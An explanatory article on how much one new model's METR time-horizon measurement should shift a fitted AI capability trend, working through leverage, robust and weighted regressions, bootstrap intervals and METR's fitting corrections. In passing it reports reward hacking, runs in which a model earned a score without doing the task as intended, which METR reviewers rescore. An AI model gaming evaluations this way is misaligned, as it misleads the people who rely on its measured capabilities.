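# How much one new model should change an AI capability trend

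## What a capability trend is and how a new model enters it

An AI capability trend is a line through measurements of successive AI models, plotted by release date. Forecasters use the slope to measure the speed of progress and extend the line to estimate when AI systems will reach a level that none has reached yet. The best-known trend comes from METR, a research non-profit that tracks how long a software task AI models can complete. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) credit METR's plot with helping to set off calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

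Every notable release adds a point to the end of the trend line, and people usually argue about whether progress has sped up. The point is a less direct observation than it looks on a chart, because METR first reduces each model's test results to one number. It then fits a line through the numbers for all the models.

### From test runs to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. It used 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering and machine-learning research. The easiest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. A harder one, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours. Skilled professionals were timed on most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the task's human time. For 21 tasks, the researchers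 had to estimate it. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure.

Models succeed often on short tasks and rarely on long ones. Kwa and colleagues describe the decline with a logistic curve, the standard S-shaped curve for probabilities:

P(success) = σ( β · (log₂ h − log₂ t) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the task's human time. The fit finds two numbers for each model: h, its time horizon, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a task with t equal to h the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half, so h is the length of task at which the model has a 50% chance. (Any base of logarithm would do. Base 2 is handy because one unit is then one doubling.)

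For example, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6 would have an 86% chance of succeeding at a 15-minute task, 65% at a one-hour task and 35% at a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, would be about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. This β is invented but realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

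The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an AI system can work unattended, as is often assumed. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page on which METR posts its results. A model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task at its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model's horizon therefore depends a good deal on which tasks are in the suite, and the same model could have had a noticeably higher or lower horizon with a different set of two-hour tasks.

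METR takes at least one to two weeks to add a new model to the chart. Its staff connect the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and tune the set-up on a small set of practice tasks. They then run the model six times on each task in the main set, about a thousand runs in all. Reviewers look for reward hacks (runs in which the model got the score without doing the work as intended) and rescore them where necessary. METR doesn't do this for every release, and it warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

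### From horizons to a doubling time

Once each model has a horizon, the trend itself is simple. METR takes the logarithm of every horizon, plots it against the date on which the developer announced the model, and fits a straight line by least squares, which means choosing the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible:

log₂ h = a + b · x

With x in years, the slope b is the number of doublings per year, and the doubling time is 365/b days. Suppose the line rises from two hours to sixteen over a year. This eightfold increase takes the base-2 logarithm from 1 to 4, which is three doublings, or one about every 122 days. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for models released between 2019 and early 2025, which is about 1.8 doublings, or 3.4-fold growth, per year. Most later estimates are shorter, and they vary with the models,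 start date and tasks used in the fit.

A straight line on a logarithmic scale represents exponential growth, but the method doesn't assume that growth is exponential. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons, only to plot them. The points could therefore have fallen on any curve.

The method assumes that the odds of success fall by the same proportion with each doubling of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models by letting the data determine how difficulty for an AI system rises with human time. They found that the relation is close to linear over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. They estimate that moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Progress could therefore seem to speed up and then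 slow down as models pass through the flat stretch, even if the underlying improvement is steady. This is a weakness in treating every doubling as an equal gain, though a smaller one for current models, whose horizons are well above 30 minutes.

### A second yardstick: the Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's tasks are nearly all about software. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, covers more ground: the research institute Epoch AI computes it from 41 benchmarks, which are standard test sets for AI models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α, and the expected score is

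score = σ( α · (C − D) )

This is the same S-curve as METR's, but METR bases difficulty on human working time, while Epoch estimates it from the scores themselves. A benchmark on which strong models do badly is therefore rated as hard. This lets Epoch combine tests on which no human has been timed, but it loses time as a natural unit. Adding ten to every C and every D would change no prediction, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. The size of a step is arbitrary too. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains.

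Epoch AI gives the trend in points a year because differences are meaningful on such a scale. A doubled score doesn't mean doubled capability, just as 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. The best score rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds for the frontier since September 2024. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of METR's time horizon (R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit), so a steady number of points a year corresponds to a steady doubling time for the time horizon.

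METR's original method fits a separate curve to each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the older models' time horizons. Epoch estimates all model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together, so a new model's scores can slightly change the older models' estimates.

### What hangs on the slope

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their line to a horizon of 167 hours, roughly the number of hours a person works in a month. They chose a month partly because new employees begin to cover their cost to their employer after about that long. Going from a horizon of 12 hours to 167 hours is a 13.9-fold increase, or 3.8 doublings. That would take 11.4 months at a doubling time of three months, 15.2 months at four, and 26.6 months at seven. All three doubling times are within the range seriously proposed for recent years, and the longest wait is more than twice the shortest.

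The original forecast also depended on which years were used to fit the trend. Using the trend since 2019, Kwa and colleagues put their central estimate for a 167-hour horizon in mid-2029. Using only the 2024 and 2025 trend, they put half of the probability in 2027 or earlier. One of the paper's main authors later wrote in a METR note that the numbers worth estimating had been the long-run slope and the date of the 167-hour horizon, "not the exact time horizon of any particular model."

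The twelve-hour starting point was chosen for convenience, and the frontier has moved past it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), published by METR on 20 November 2026, presents new evaluations of public models. According to a press account of these results relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a working week, and the frontier horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon needs about two more doublings to reach a working month, which would take a little over seven months at the recent pace and a little over fourteen at the old one. The latest model's result now affects the projected date of a one-month horizon much more than it did in early 2025, when most of the doublings were still to come.

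### Level, slope and shape

When a new model's horizon is above or below the trend line, the question is how much to change the trend's level (how high the line is today), its slope (how fast it rises) and its shape (whether it is straight on the logarithmic scale or bends).

Suppose the trend stands at 12 hours today with a doubling time of four months, and a new model scores 24 hours. The surprise, which is the new reading minus the old trend's prediction, is one doubling. A forecaster could attribute it to luck or measurement error and leave the trend unchanged. The table compares that choice with three others, each of which changes only one part of the trend. The second target is a working year, twelve times 167 hours.

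| What the forecaster changes | Months until 167 hours | Months until 2,004 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.2 | 29.5 |
| Level: today's value is 24 hours instead of 12 | 11.2 | 25.5 |
| Slope: the doubling time is three months instead of four | 11.4 | 22.2 |
| Shape: the next doubling takes four months, and each one after it a tenth less time than the last | 13.2 | 21.6 |

A higher level and a steeper slope give practically the same date for the working month, but their dates for the working year are more than three months apart. Raising the level by one doubling brings every future date forward by one doubling time, here four months. A steeper slope brings distant dates forward by more than near ones, and a bend in the curve has an even greater effect on distant dates. A forecast for next year therefore doesn't depend much on which of the three has changed, but a forecast for 2030 does.

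A reading can easily be informative about a trend's level but not much about its slope. Suppose a task suite is too easy for AI systems and doubles every model's measured horizon. Every point, and so the trend line, moves up by one unit on the logarithmic scale, but the slope stays the same. Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope more than any single horizon because the errors of different models are highly correlated, since an easy draw of tasks raises all their horizons. Revising the suite likewise changes the slope only if the horizons of older and newer models move by different amounts on that scale. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on an enlarged set of tasks, individual horizons moved somewhat, though generally within their earlier confidence intervals.

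Real progress can do this as well, since a developer might find an improvement that lifts its models once, after which the old pace resumes from a higher starting point. In November 2026 the blogger thezvi granted, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI systems building better AI systems), that from public models alone one could argue for a single step at Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. He argued that this case fails once Anthropic's unreleased internal models are included, because their scores point to a faster rate. Both sides accept that the recent readings are high, but they disagree about whether the level or the slope has changed, which leads to very different forecasts.

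Refitting the line with the new point doesn't show whether the trend's level, slope or shape has changed. Least squares divides the surprise between level and slope in proportions that depend only on the release dates in the data, whatever caused the surprise. It assigns nothing to shape, because a straight line can't bend. I see no reason to expect this division to match what happened in a particular case.

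It makes sense for a forecaster to work out first how far the new model's data point can move the fitted line (its leverage), how wrong the reading might be, which models, start date and tasks the fit uses, and whether other benchmarks agree. After that, it is worth asking whether the curve has bent and whether the model is an outlier, a step or the start of a lasting speed-up. The forecaster can then update the trend by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, and test the updating rule on past releases.

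## How far the newest point moves the fitted line

Only release dates determine how a refit splits a surprise between level and slope, so a forecaster can calculate on release day, before anyone has tested the model, how far each doubling of surprise would move the line. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, so a forecaster could have done this calculation fifteen days before METR added the model's reading to the chart.

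### Leverage and gain

Write x for a model's release date and y for the base-2 logarithm of its time horizon. With n models, let x̄ and ȳ be the averages, and let Sxx be the sum of the squared distances (x − x̄)². The least-squares line always passes through the point (x̄, ȳ), and its slope is

b = Σ (x − x̄) · y / Sxx

Now raise one model's reading by one doubling and leave the others alone. The average ȳ rises by 1/n, and the slope rises by that model's (x − x̄)/Sxx. The height of the line at the model's own date is ȳ + b · (x − x̄), so it rises by

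L = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Sxx

This is the model's leverage. (Textbooks write it h, but h already stands for the time horizon.) The 1/n comes from lifting the whole line and the other term from tilting it. A leverage of 0.58 means that when the point moves up by one doubling, the line at that date follows it 58% of the way. The slope's response is the gain:

gain = (x − x̄) / Sxx

A new release adds a point, whereas these formulas describe moving one that is already there. They still apply. Suppose the new model lands exactly on the old line. Refitting then changes nothing, because the old line already fits the old points as well as a line can and misses the new one by zero. Next, move the point from the line to its actual reading, which is a move of exactly the surprise. So, with x̄ and Sxx computed with the new model included:

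change in slope = gain × surprise

change in the line's height at the new date = L × surprise

Leverage is lowest, at 1/n, for a model released on the average date, and the leverages of all the models add up to 2. A laboratory researcher estimating a slope can take extra measurements at both ends of the range, but a forecaster can't choose when models are released. Each new release comes after all the others, so the newest model is always further from the average date than any other model, except perhaps the oldest. Its leverage falls as later models are released.

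For n models at equal intervals of d years, the newest is (n − 1)d/2 years after the average date, and Sxx is n(n² − 1)d²/12. Substituting these gives a leverage of 2(2n − 1)/(n(n + 1)) and a gain of 6/(n(n + 1)d). The table assumes one model every three months.

| Models in the fit | Leverage of the newest | Gain (doublings a year per doubling of surprise) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
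| 10 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

Doubling the number of models roughly halves the leverage but cuts the gain to about a quarter, because a longer line is harder to tilt. Short fits are still common because people who suspect a recent speed-up leave out the older models. *METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls METR's first suggestion that growth had sped up from 2024 speculative because it rested on only six data points. With six evenly spaced models, more than half of any surprise in the last one goes into the line's current level.

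### Five models, by hand

An example with five models shows all of this in numbers. Using so few keeps the arithmetic easy to follow, but a serious forecast would use more data.

| Model | Release date | Days since the first | Horizon (minutes) | log₂ of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 0 | 60 | 5.907 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 51 | 121 | 6.919 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 164 | 214 | 7.741 |
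| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 273 | 320 | 8.322 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 346 | 719 | 9.490 |

The horizons are not fully comparable. The four from 2025 come from the table METR published in January 2026, before it corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March. The Opus 4.6 figure, 11 hours 59 minutes, comes from after the correction. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

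The four 2025 models have an average date of day 122. Their distances from it are −122, −71, 42 and 151 days, and the squares of these distances add up to 44,490. Multiplying each distance by the model's logarithm and adding the results gives 369.9, so the slope is 369.9/44,490, or 0.00831 doublings a day. That is 3.03 doublings a year, a doubling time of 120 days. The average logarithm is 7.222, and Opus 4.6 came 224 days after the average date, so the line fitted to these four models predicts 7.222 + 224 × 0.00831 = 9.085 for it, which is 543 minutes, or about nine hours.

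METR measured 719 minutes. The surprise is 9.490 − 9.085, or 0.41 doublings.

Including Opus 4.6 moves the average date to day 166.8 and raises Sxx to 84,631. Opus 4.6 is 179.2 days from the average, so its leverage is 1/5 + 179.2²/84,631 = 0.58. The gain, which is the change in slope per doubling of surprise, is 179.2/84,631 doublings a day, or 0.77 doublings a year. Multiplying 0.77 by the surprise of 0.41 gives 0.31, so the slope should rise from 3.03 to 3.35 doublings a year, a doubling time of 109 days. Refitting all five points also gives 109 days.

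The new point also changes the line's level. At Opus 4.6's release date, the line rises by 0.58 × 0.41 = 0.23 doublings, from 543 minutes to 639. At the other end, the fitted horizon for February 2025 falls from 74 minutes to 71, because the straight line tilts to get closer to the high point at its right-hand end. Testing a model released a year later provided no new evidence about early 2025.

### Why the residual looks so small

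The new line passes close to Opus 4.6. The model's residual, its vertical distance from the line, is only 0.17 doublings, the second smallest of the five points. Opus 4.5 and o3 stand out more on the chart.

The residual is small because the line has already moved 58% of the way to the point, leaving a residual equal to 42% of the surprise. In general, a point's residual is (1 − L) times its surprise, where L is its leverage, so a point with a leverage of 0.9 would have a residual one tenth the size of its surprise, however large the surprise was. To judge whether a reading is unusual, a forecaster should compare it with the line fitted without it.

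On that comparison, Opus 4.6 is still not an outlier by any usual test, even though it changed the fitted doubling time by 11 days. Its result differed from the prediction by 0.41 doublings. Judging by the scatter of the four older models, the standard error of a prediction for its date is 0.52 doublings. The 95% prediction interval is wide, from about 2 hours to about 42, because four points give a very poor estimate of how much models normally scatter.

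The simplest measure of influence is the leave-one-out slope, which a forecaster gets by deleting one model and refitting. A more general one is Cook's distance, which covers the whole line. It adds up the squared changes in all the fitted values when the forecaster deletes a model, and divides by twice the residual variance s² (the sum of squared residuals divided by n − 2). For a straight line this comes to

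D = (residual² / 2s²) · L / (1 − L)²

The (1 − L)² in the denominator makes up for the line's having moved towards the point. Here are the results for the five-model fit:

| Model | Leverage | Residual (doublings) | Cook's distance | Doubling time without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.53 | −0.24 | 0.69 | 122 days |
| o3 | 0.36 | +0.31 | 0.41 | 102 days |
| GPT-5 | 0.20 | +0.09 | 0.01 | 109 days |
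| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.41 | 102 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.58 | +0.17 | 0.48 | 120 days |

None of these points reaches a Cook's distance of 1, a common threshold for closer inspection. GPT-5's date is almost exactly the average, so the model has practically no effect on the slope, whatever its horizon.

The oldest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, has the most influence on the fitted line. Deleting it lengthens the doubling time to 122 days, slightly more than deleting Opus 4.6 does. This is easy to overlook in a debate about whether to believe the newest reading. The forecaster chose to start the window at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that choice affected the slope as much as the release of Opus 4.6 did.

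### Moving one reading across its interval

METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). It is this wide because few tasks in the suite were long enough to show what the model could not do. The table below changes only the estimate for Opus 4.6 and keeps the four older models fixed. Each slope is 3.03 plus 0.77 times the surprise.

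| Reading for Opus 4.6 | Surprise (doublings) | Change in slope | Slope (doublings a year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | −0.86 | −0.66 | 2.37 | 154 days |
| 8 hours | −0.18 | −0.14 | 2.90 | 126 days |
| 12 hours | +0.41 | +0.31 | 3.35 | 109 days |
| 14.5 hours | +0.68 | +0.53 | 3.56 | 103 days |
| 20 hours | +1.14 | +0.88 | 3.92 | 93 days |
| 66 hours | +2.87 | +2.22 | 5.25 | 70 days |

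The same five models are evidence of a slowdown at the lower end of the interval and of a dramatic speed-up at the upper end. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the lower end more precisely as 5.3 hours, which makes the longest doubling time 150 days instead of 154.

The middle rows use figures from Joel Becker of METR, who told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate from about fourteen and a half hours to something like eight or twenty. In this fit, eight hours gives a doubling time of 126 days and twenty gives 93. Becker's fourteen and a half hours appears to be the estimate from before the March correction. Using it puts all five models on pre-correction estimates and gives a doubling time of 103 days, so mixing estimates from before and after the correction changes the result by about six days.

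The effect on forecasts is larger still. The five-model line reaches a horizon of 167 hours, a month of human work, in April 2027, and the four-model line reaches it in late June 2027. If Opus 4.6 were at 5 hours, the date would be January 2028, and if it were at 66 hours, the date would have been August 2026. August 2026 has passed, and the frontier is at about a working week, according to the latest press account.

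Distant forecasts move so much because the tilt keeps adding to the lift. At any date x, a surprise changes the line's height by

(1/n + gain × (x − x̄)) × surprise

At Opus 4.6's own release date, the bracket equals its leverage, 0.58. It reaches 1 in late August 2026 and 1.28 at the end of that year, so from September 2026 onwards the refit raises the forecast by more than the surprise itself. The reading was 0.41 doublings above the old line, but the forecast for the end of 2026 rises by 0.52 doublings, from 60 hours to 86. The larger rise is reasonable if the slope has changed. If the reading was high through luck or measurement error, the refit enlarges that error in the forecast.

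Cotra made a much bigger revision after the same release. In January 2026 her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, and in March she guessed that it would be over 100, a rise of more than two doublings. Her revision was bigger partly because her January figure relied on the long-run trend. A line from Opus 4.5 at that trend's 196-day doubling time would have put Opus 4.6 about 0.8 doublings below METR's estimate. She also drew on evidence that no refit uses. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that she counted as taking people more than eight hours, and AI agents had by then written a web browser and a compiler. She wrote that she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally. I think the additional evidence made her revision defensible, though the regression alone would not have supported it.

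### More models, less pull

Using a longer window makes a fit less sensitive to its newest point. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) refitted 18 models released between March 2023 and December 2025 and found a doubling time of 121 days using METR's logistic curves, nearly the same as the 120 days of the four-model line. Adding its release date to those of the 18 models gives Opus 4.6 a leverage of 0.15 and a gain of 0.09.

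A new model that lands one full doubling above the trend would shorten the doubling time fitted to 18 models from 121 days to about 118. It would shorten the doubling time fitted to four models from 120 days to 96. Two forecasters who agree on the old trend and the new reading can therefore get quite different slopes, just because one started the chart earlier.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat*, another LessWrong post, argues that METR's measurements are good enough to show the trend over several years but too noisy to show it over short periods. The five-model fit supports this. Even without METR's intervals, the scatter of the five points around their line gives a 95% confidence interval of 79 to 174 days for the doubling time. The move from 120 days to 109 is small by comparison.

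A line fitted over the long window would respond just as slowly to a real change of pace. If growth had permanently sped up at Opus 4.6, the 19-model line would take many more releases to reflect it. A curve that can bend would respond sooner, but its newest point has even more leverage than the newest point on a line.

### Robust and weighted fits

Statisticians have several alternatives to ordinary least squares for data with suspect points, and these methods differ in how they treat one at the end of a line.

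Theil–Sen regression takes the slope between every pair of models and uses the median. The five models form ten pairs. The lowest slope is 1.9 doublings a year, between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, and the highest is 7.2, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, which came out only 51 days apart. The median is 3.37 doublings a year, or one every 108 days. Without Opus 4.6 it is 2.94, or one every 124 days. Adding the new model changes this estimate slightly more than it changes the least-squares estimate, even though Theil–Sen is known as a robust method.

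The newest model is in four of the ten pairs, and four slopes moving together can shift the median a long way. With Theil–Sen, though, the doubling time can't fall below 64 days however high the reading for Opus 4.6, or exceed 172 days however low the reading. Least squares has no such limits. Theil–Sen's protection also improves with more data, because the newest of n models is in 2/n of the pairs, which is a tenth of them for 20 models.

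Huber weighting gives a point full weight while its residual is below a threshold, usually 1.345 times a robust estimate of the typical residual. Beyond that, the weight is inversely proportional to the size of the residual. The forecaster refits the line with the new weights and repeats until the weights stop changing. For the actual reading of 12 hours, no residual exceeds the threshold, so every weight stays at 1 and the result is the same as with least squares, 109 days.

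The Huber procedure can do worse than least squares when the newest reading is badly wrong. Suppose METR had reported 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The least-squares line would have passed 1.21 doublings below Opus 4.6 and 1.37 above Opus 4.5. The Huber procedure would then discount Opus 4.5 more heavily, because its residual is larger. This moves the line closer to Opus 4.6, whose residual shrinks and whose weight rises again. Once the weights settle, Opus 4.6 has its full weight and Opus 4.5 has 0.64. The doubling time is then 66 days, further from the old trend than the 70 days from least squares.

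Any method that starts from a least-squares line and discounts large residuals can fail this way, because a high-leverage point can have a modest residual while causing a large one at a neighbouring point. Some robust methods address this by directly reducing the weight of high-leverage points. In a trend over time, however, that means giving the newest model less weight because it is new, even if METR has measured it perfectly, and losing much of what a forecaster hoped to learn from it.

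Weighted least squares discounts a point for a better reason, which is that the model was measured less precisely. It weights each point by one over the square of its standard error. If we read METR's intervals as 95% intervals on the logarithmic scale, the standard errors are 0.44 doublings for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.37 for o3, 0.52 for GPT-5, 0.54 for Opus 4.5 and 0.95 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 then gets between a seventh and a third as much weight as each of the others. Its leverage halves to 0.29 and the gain falls to 0.38.

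| Method | Without Opus 4.6 | With Opus 4.6 at 5 hours | At 12 hours | At 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 120 days | 154 days | 109 days | 70 days |
| Theil–Sen | 124 days | 153 days | 108 days | 71 days |
| Huber weights | 120 days | 154 days | 109 days | 66 days |
| Weighted least squares | 120 days | 135 days | 115 days | 89 days |

Weighted least squares is the only one of the four methods that makes the result much less dependent on where Opus 4.6 really lies in its interval. It comes closest to applying Bayes' rule to a noisy measurement, and it seems to me the sensible default for a short trend with an uncertain newest point.

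The weights are still easy to get wrong. They account for measurement error but not for model-to-model scatter, which affects a precisely measured model as much as a poorly measured one. Including scatter would make the weights more equal and move the answer back towards 109 days. The method also treats the models' errors as independent, though METR tests all of them on much the same tasks. And it uses a single standard error for each reading, which treats errors in either direction as equally likely, but the interval for Opus 4.6 extends about 1.3 doublings below the central estimate and 2.5 above it.

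## How uncertain a single model's measurement is

Weighted least squares requires a standard error for every model. For Claude Opus 4.6 it is 0.95 doublings, calculated from METR's confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. That interval accounts for which tasks happen to be in the suite, which METR considers the largest source of error. It doesn't account for the choice of curve, mistakes in the human completion times or disputes about scoring. Some of these errors raise or lower all the models' horizons together, which doesn't change the trend's slope, but others mainly affect the newest model and do change it.

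### How METR computes its intervals

METR uses a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary if someone repeated the measurement with a new sample. A computer makes substitute samples from the existing 228 tasks, which belong to about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks. As METR explained in its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, the computer draws families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then redraws the tasks within each family, and the model's attempts at each task, in the same way. Finally, it fits the logistic curve to the resampled data and records the horizon. After many repetitions, the confidence interval is the range spanned by the middle 95% of the recorded horizons.

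The bootstrap has to redraw families and tasks because attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. When a model passes a task every time, eight attempts contain little more information than one. Running a model more often on the same tasks does little to narrow its interval, so METR needs more tasks, preferably from new families.

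METR has the fewest tasks at the lengths that matter most for the newest models. *How to game the METR plot* (LessWrong user shash42, 2025) pointed out that only 14 tasks in METR's first suite were between one and four hours long, the range in which frontier models made their progress in 2025. The enlarged suite, TH1.1, has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. No task is longer than 30 hours.

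This shortage leaves the upper end of the interval poorly constrained, because the fit needs failures on long tasks to put an upper limit on a 50% horizon. Suppose most of a model's failures on the longest tasks came from three of the 80 families. A random draw leaves out any one family 37% of the time and all three about 5% of the time. In those draws the model seems to have almost no failures on long tasks, and the fitted curve falls to 50% only at task lengths far beyond the longest in the suite. The upper limit of a 95% interval depends on the highest 2.5% of the draws, so these draws are enough to push it very high. The lower limit is firmer because the suite has many more tasks of medium length, and no draw leaves them all out.

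Long tasks reduce the uncertainty when METR can get them. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. A comment under *How to game the METR plot* quotes the interval as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which puts the upper limit at more than four times the estimate. After METR added long tasks, the upper limit was 2.3 times the estimate. Going much further would be expensive. Lee calculated that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and METR would also have to find a programmer free for that long.

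### From an interval to a standard deviation

A normal distribution has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, so a 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide. Measured in doublings, this gives

standard deviation = log₂(upper limit / lower limit) / 3.92

For Opus 4.6 the ratio is 66/5 = 13.2, which is 3.72 doublings, and dividing by 3.92 gives 0.95. Opus 4.5's first interval works out at 0.89 doublings and its later one at 0.54. (For an 80% interval, the divisor is 2.56.)

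A normal distribution centred on 12 hours with a standard deviation of 0.95 doublings has a 95% range of 3.3 to 44 hours. Both ends are too low because METR's interval is lopsided. Dividing the width of each half of the interval by 1.96 gives a standard deviation of 0.64 doublings below the estimate and 1.25 above it.

When a model's measured horizon is above the old trend, the lower half of the interval matters more, because it shows whether the true horizon could be as low as the trend predicted. Opus 4.6 measured 0.41 doublings above the four-model line. That is about two-thirds of a standard deviation if the standard deviation is estimated from the lower half of the interval, and less than half of one if it is estimated from the whole interval. Either way, measurement error could easily explain the gap.

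METR's intervals also treat each task's human time as exact. Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, objected that this makes them too narrow. ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty in the human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong at the end of November, and found that the intervals widened by 14%. If the interval for Opus 4.6 widened by the same percentage on the logarithmic scale, its standard deviation would rise from 0.95 to about 1.08. This correction is modest, but it covers only random error in the human times, and a systematic error would move the whole interval.

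### A better record can mean a shorter horizon

In its March note, METR also re-estimated Opus 4.6's horizon under other assumptions. It chose Opus 4.6 because that model was closest to the end of the suite, where the data constrain the curve least.

| What changes | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 h 59 min | 0 |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10–15% lower | −0.15 to −0.23 |
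| Only successes on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 h | −0.41 |
| The same steepness β for every model | about 8 h 20 min | −0.52 |
| Adjustment for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min | −0.65 |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | −0.74 |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noisy lengths | 5 h 20 min | −1.17 |

All of these are within the published interval, though the last is right at its edge, and all are lower than the published estimate. They overlap, so a forecaster shouldn't add them up, but they suggest that 12 hours is more likely too high than too low on METR's own scale.

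The strangest result came when METR replaced Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. This change can only improve the model's record, yet its time horizon fell by a quarter, to nine hours.

This happens because the fit chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures as probable as possible, measured by the sum of the logarithms of their probabilities. A failure on a task where the curve gives a 99.9% chance of success lowers this sum about ten times as much as a failure where it gives a 50% chance, because log 1000 is about ten times log 2. AI models do occasionally fail trivial tasks. The logistic curve gives these failures almost no probability, so the fit makes the whole curve flatter, which raises their probability.

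The 50% and 80% horizons that METR reports for the two versions imply a β of about 0.41 for Opus 4.6's real results and about 0.65 after the replacement. The two curves cross at a task length of between five and six hours, where both predict a success rate of about 61%. On longer tasks, the flatter curve from the real results is higher, and it falls to 50% at 12 hours rather than nine. A few failures on tasks that take a person a minute or two therefore added three hours to the horizon.

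METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the success rates. One caps the chance of success at 99.5% however short the task, another uses a curve with much thicker tails, and several don't assume any particular formula. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. METR then tested how well each method predicted results from task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with one β shared by all the models predicted best, and Nguyen and Fithian later confirmed that it beats METR's standard method on nearly every measure they tried. With the shared β, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 is a little over eight hours, which is at least as good an estimate as the published 12 hours.

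Flattened curves were also behind the mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026. Until then, its software had maximised

10 × log-likelihood − β²

instead of the log-likelihood alone. Statisticians call such a penalty regularisation, and use it to keep a fit from taking extreme values. Here the penalty favoured a small β and made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, which passes most of the suite, the 50% point is to the right of most of the tasks, and a flatter curve reaches it later. For a weak model, the 50% point is to the left of most of the tasks, and a flatter curve reaches it sooner.

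The mistake lowered the horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones, which made the trend too steep. The largest correction to a recent model was 20%, or 0.32 doublings. None of METR's intervals reflected the mistake, because every bootstrap draw repeats it.

### The tasks and their human times

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could train on them, deliberately or by accident. METR checked for this by leaving out the public tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5–10%, some up and some down, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

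Nearly all of the fall came from the five tasks of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on a task that Opus 4.5 had always failed, and did far better on three others. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good at optimisation problems like these. METR explains that a handful of tasks can move one model's horizon a long way, which seems right. Still, dropping the public tasks would have been a reasonable choice to make in advance, and it would have changed the surprise from +0.41 doublings to about −0.33.

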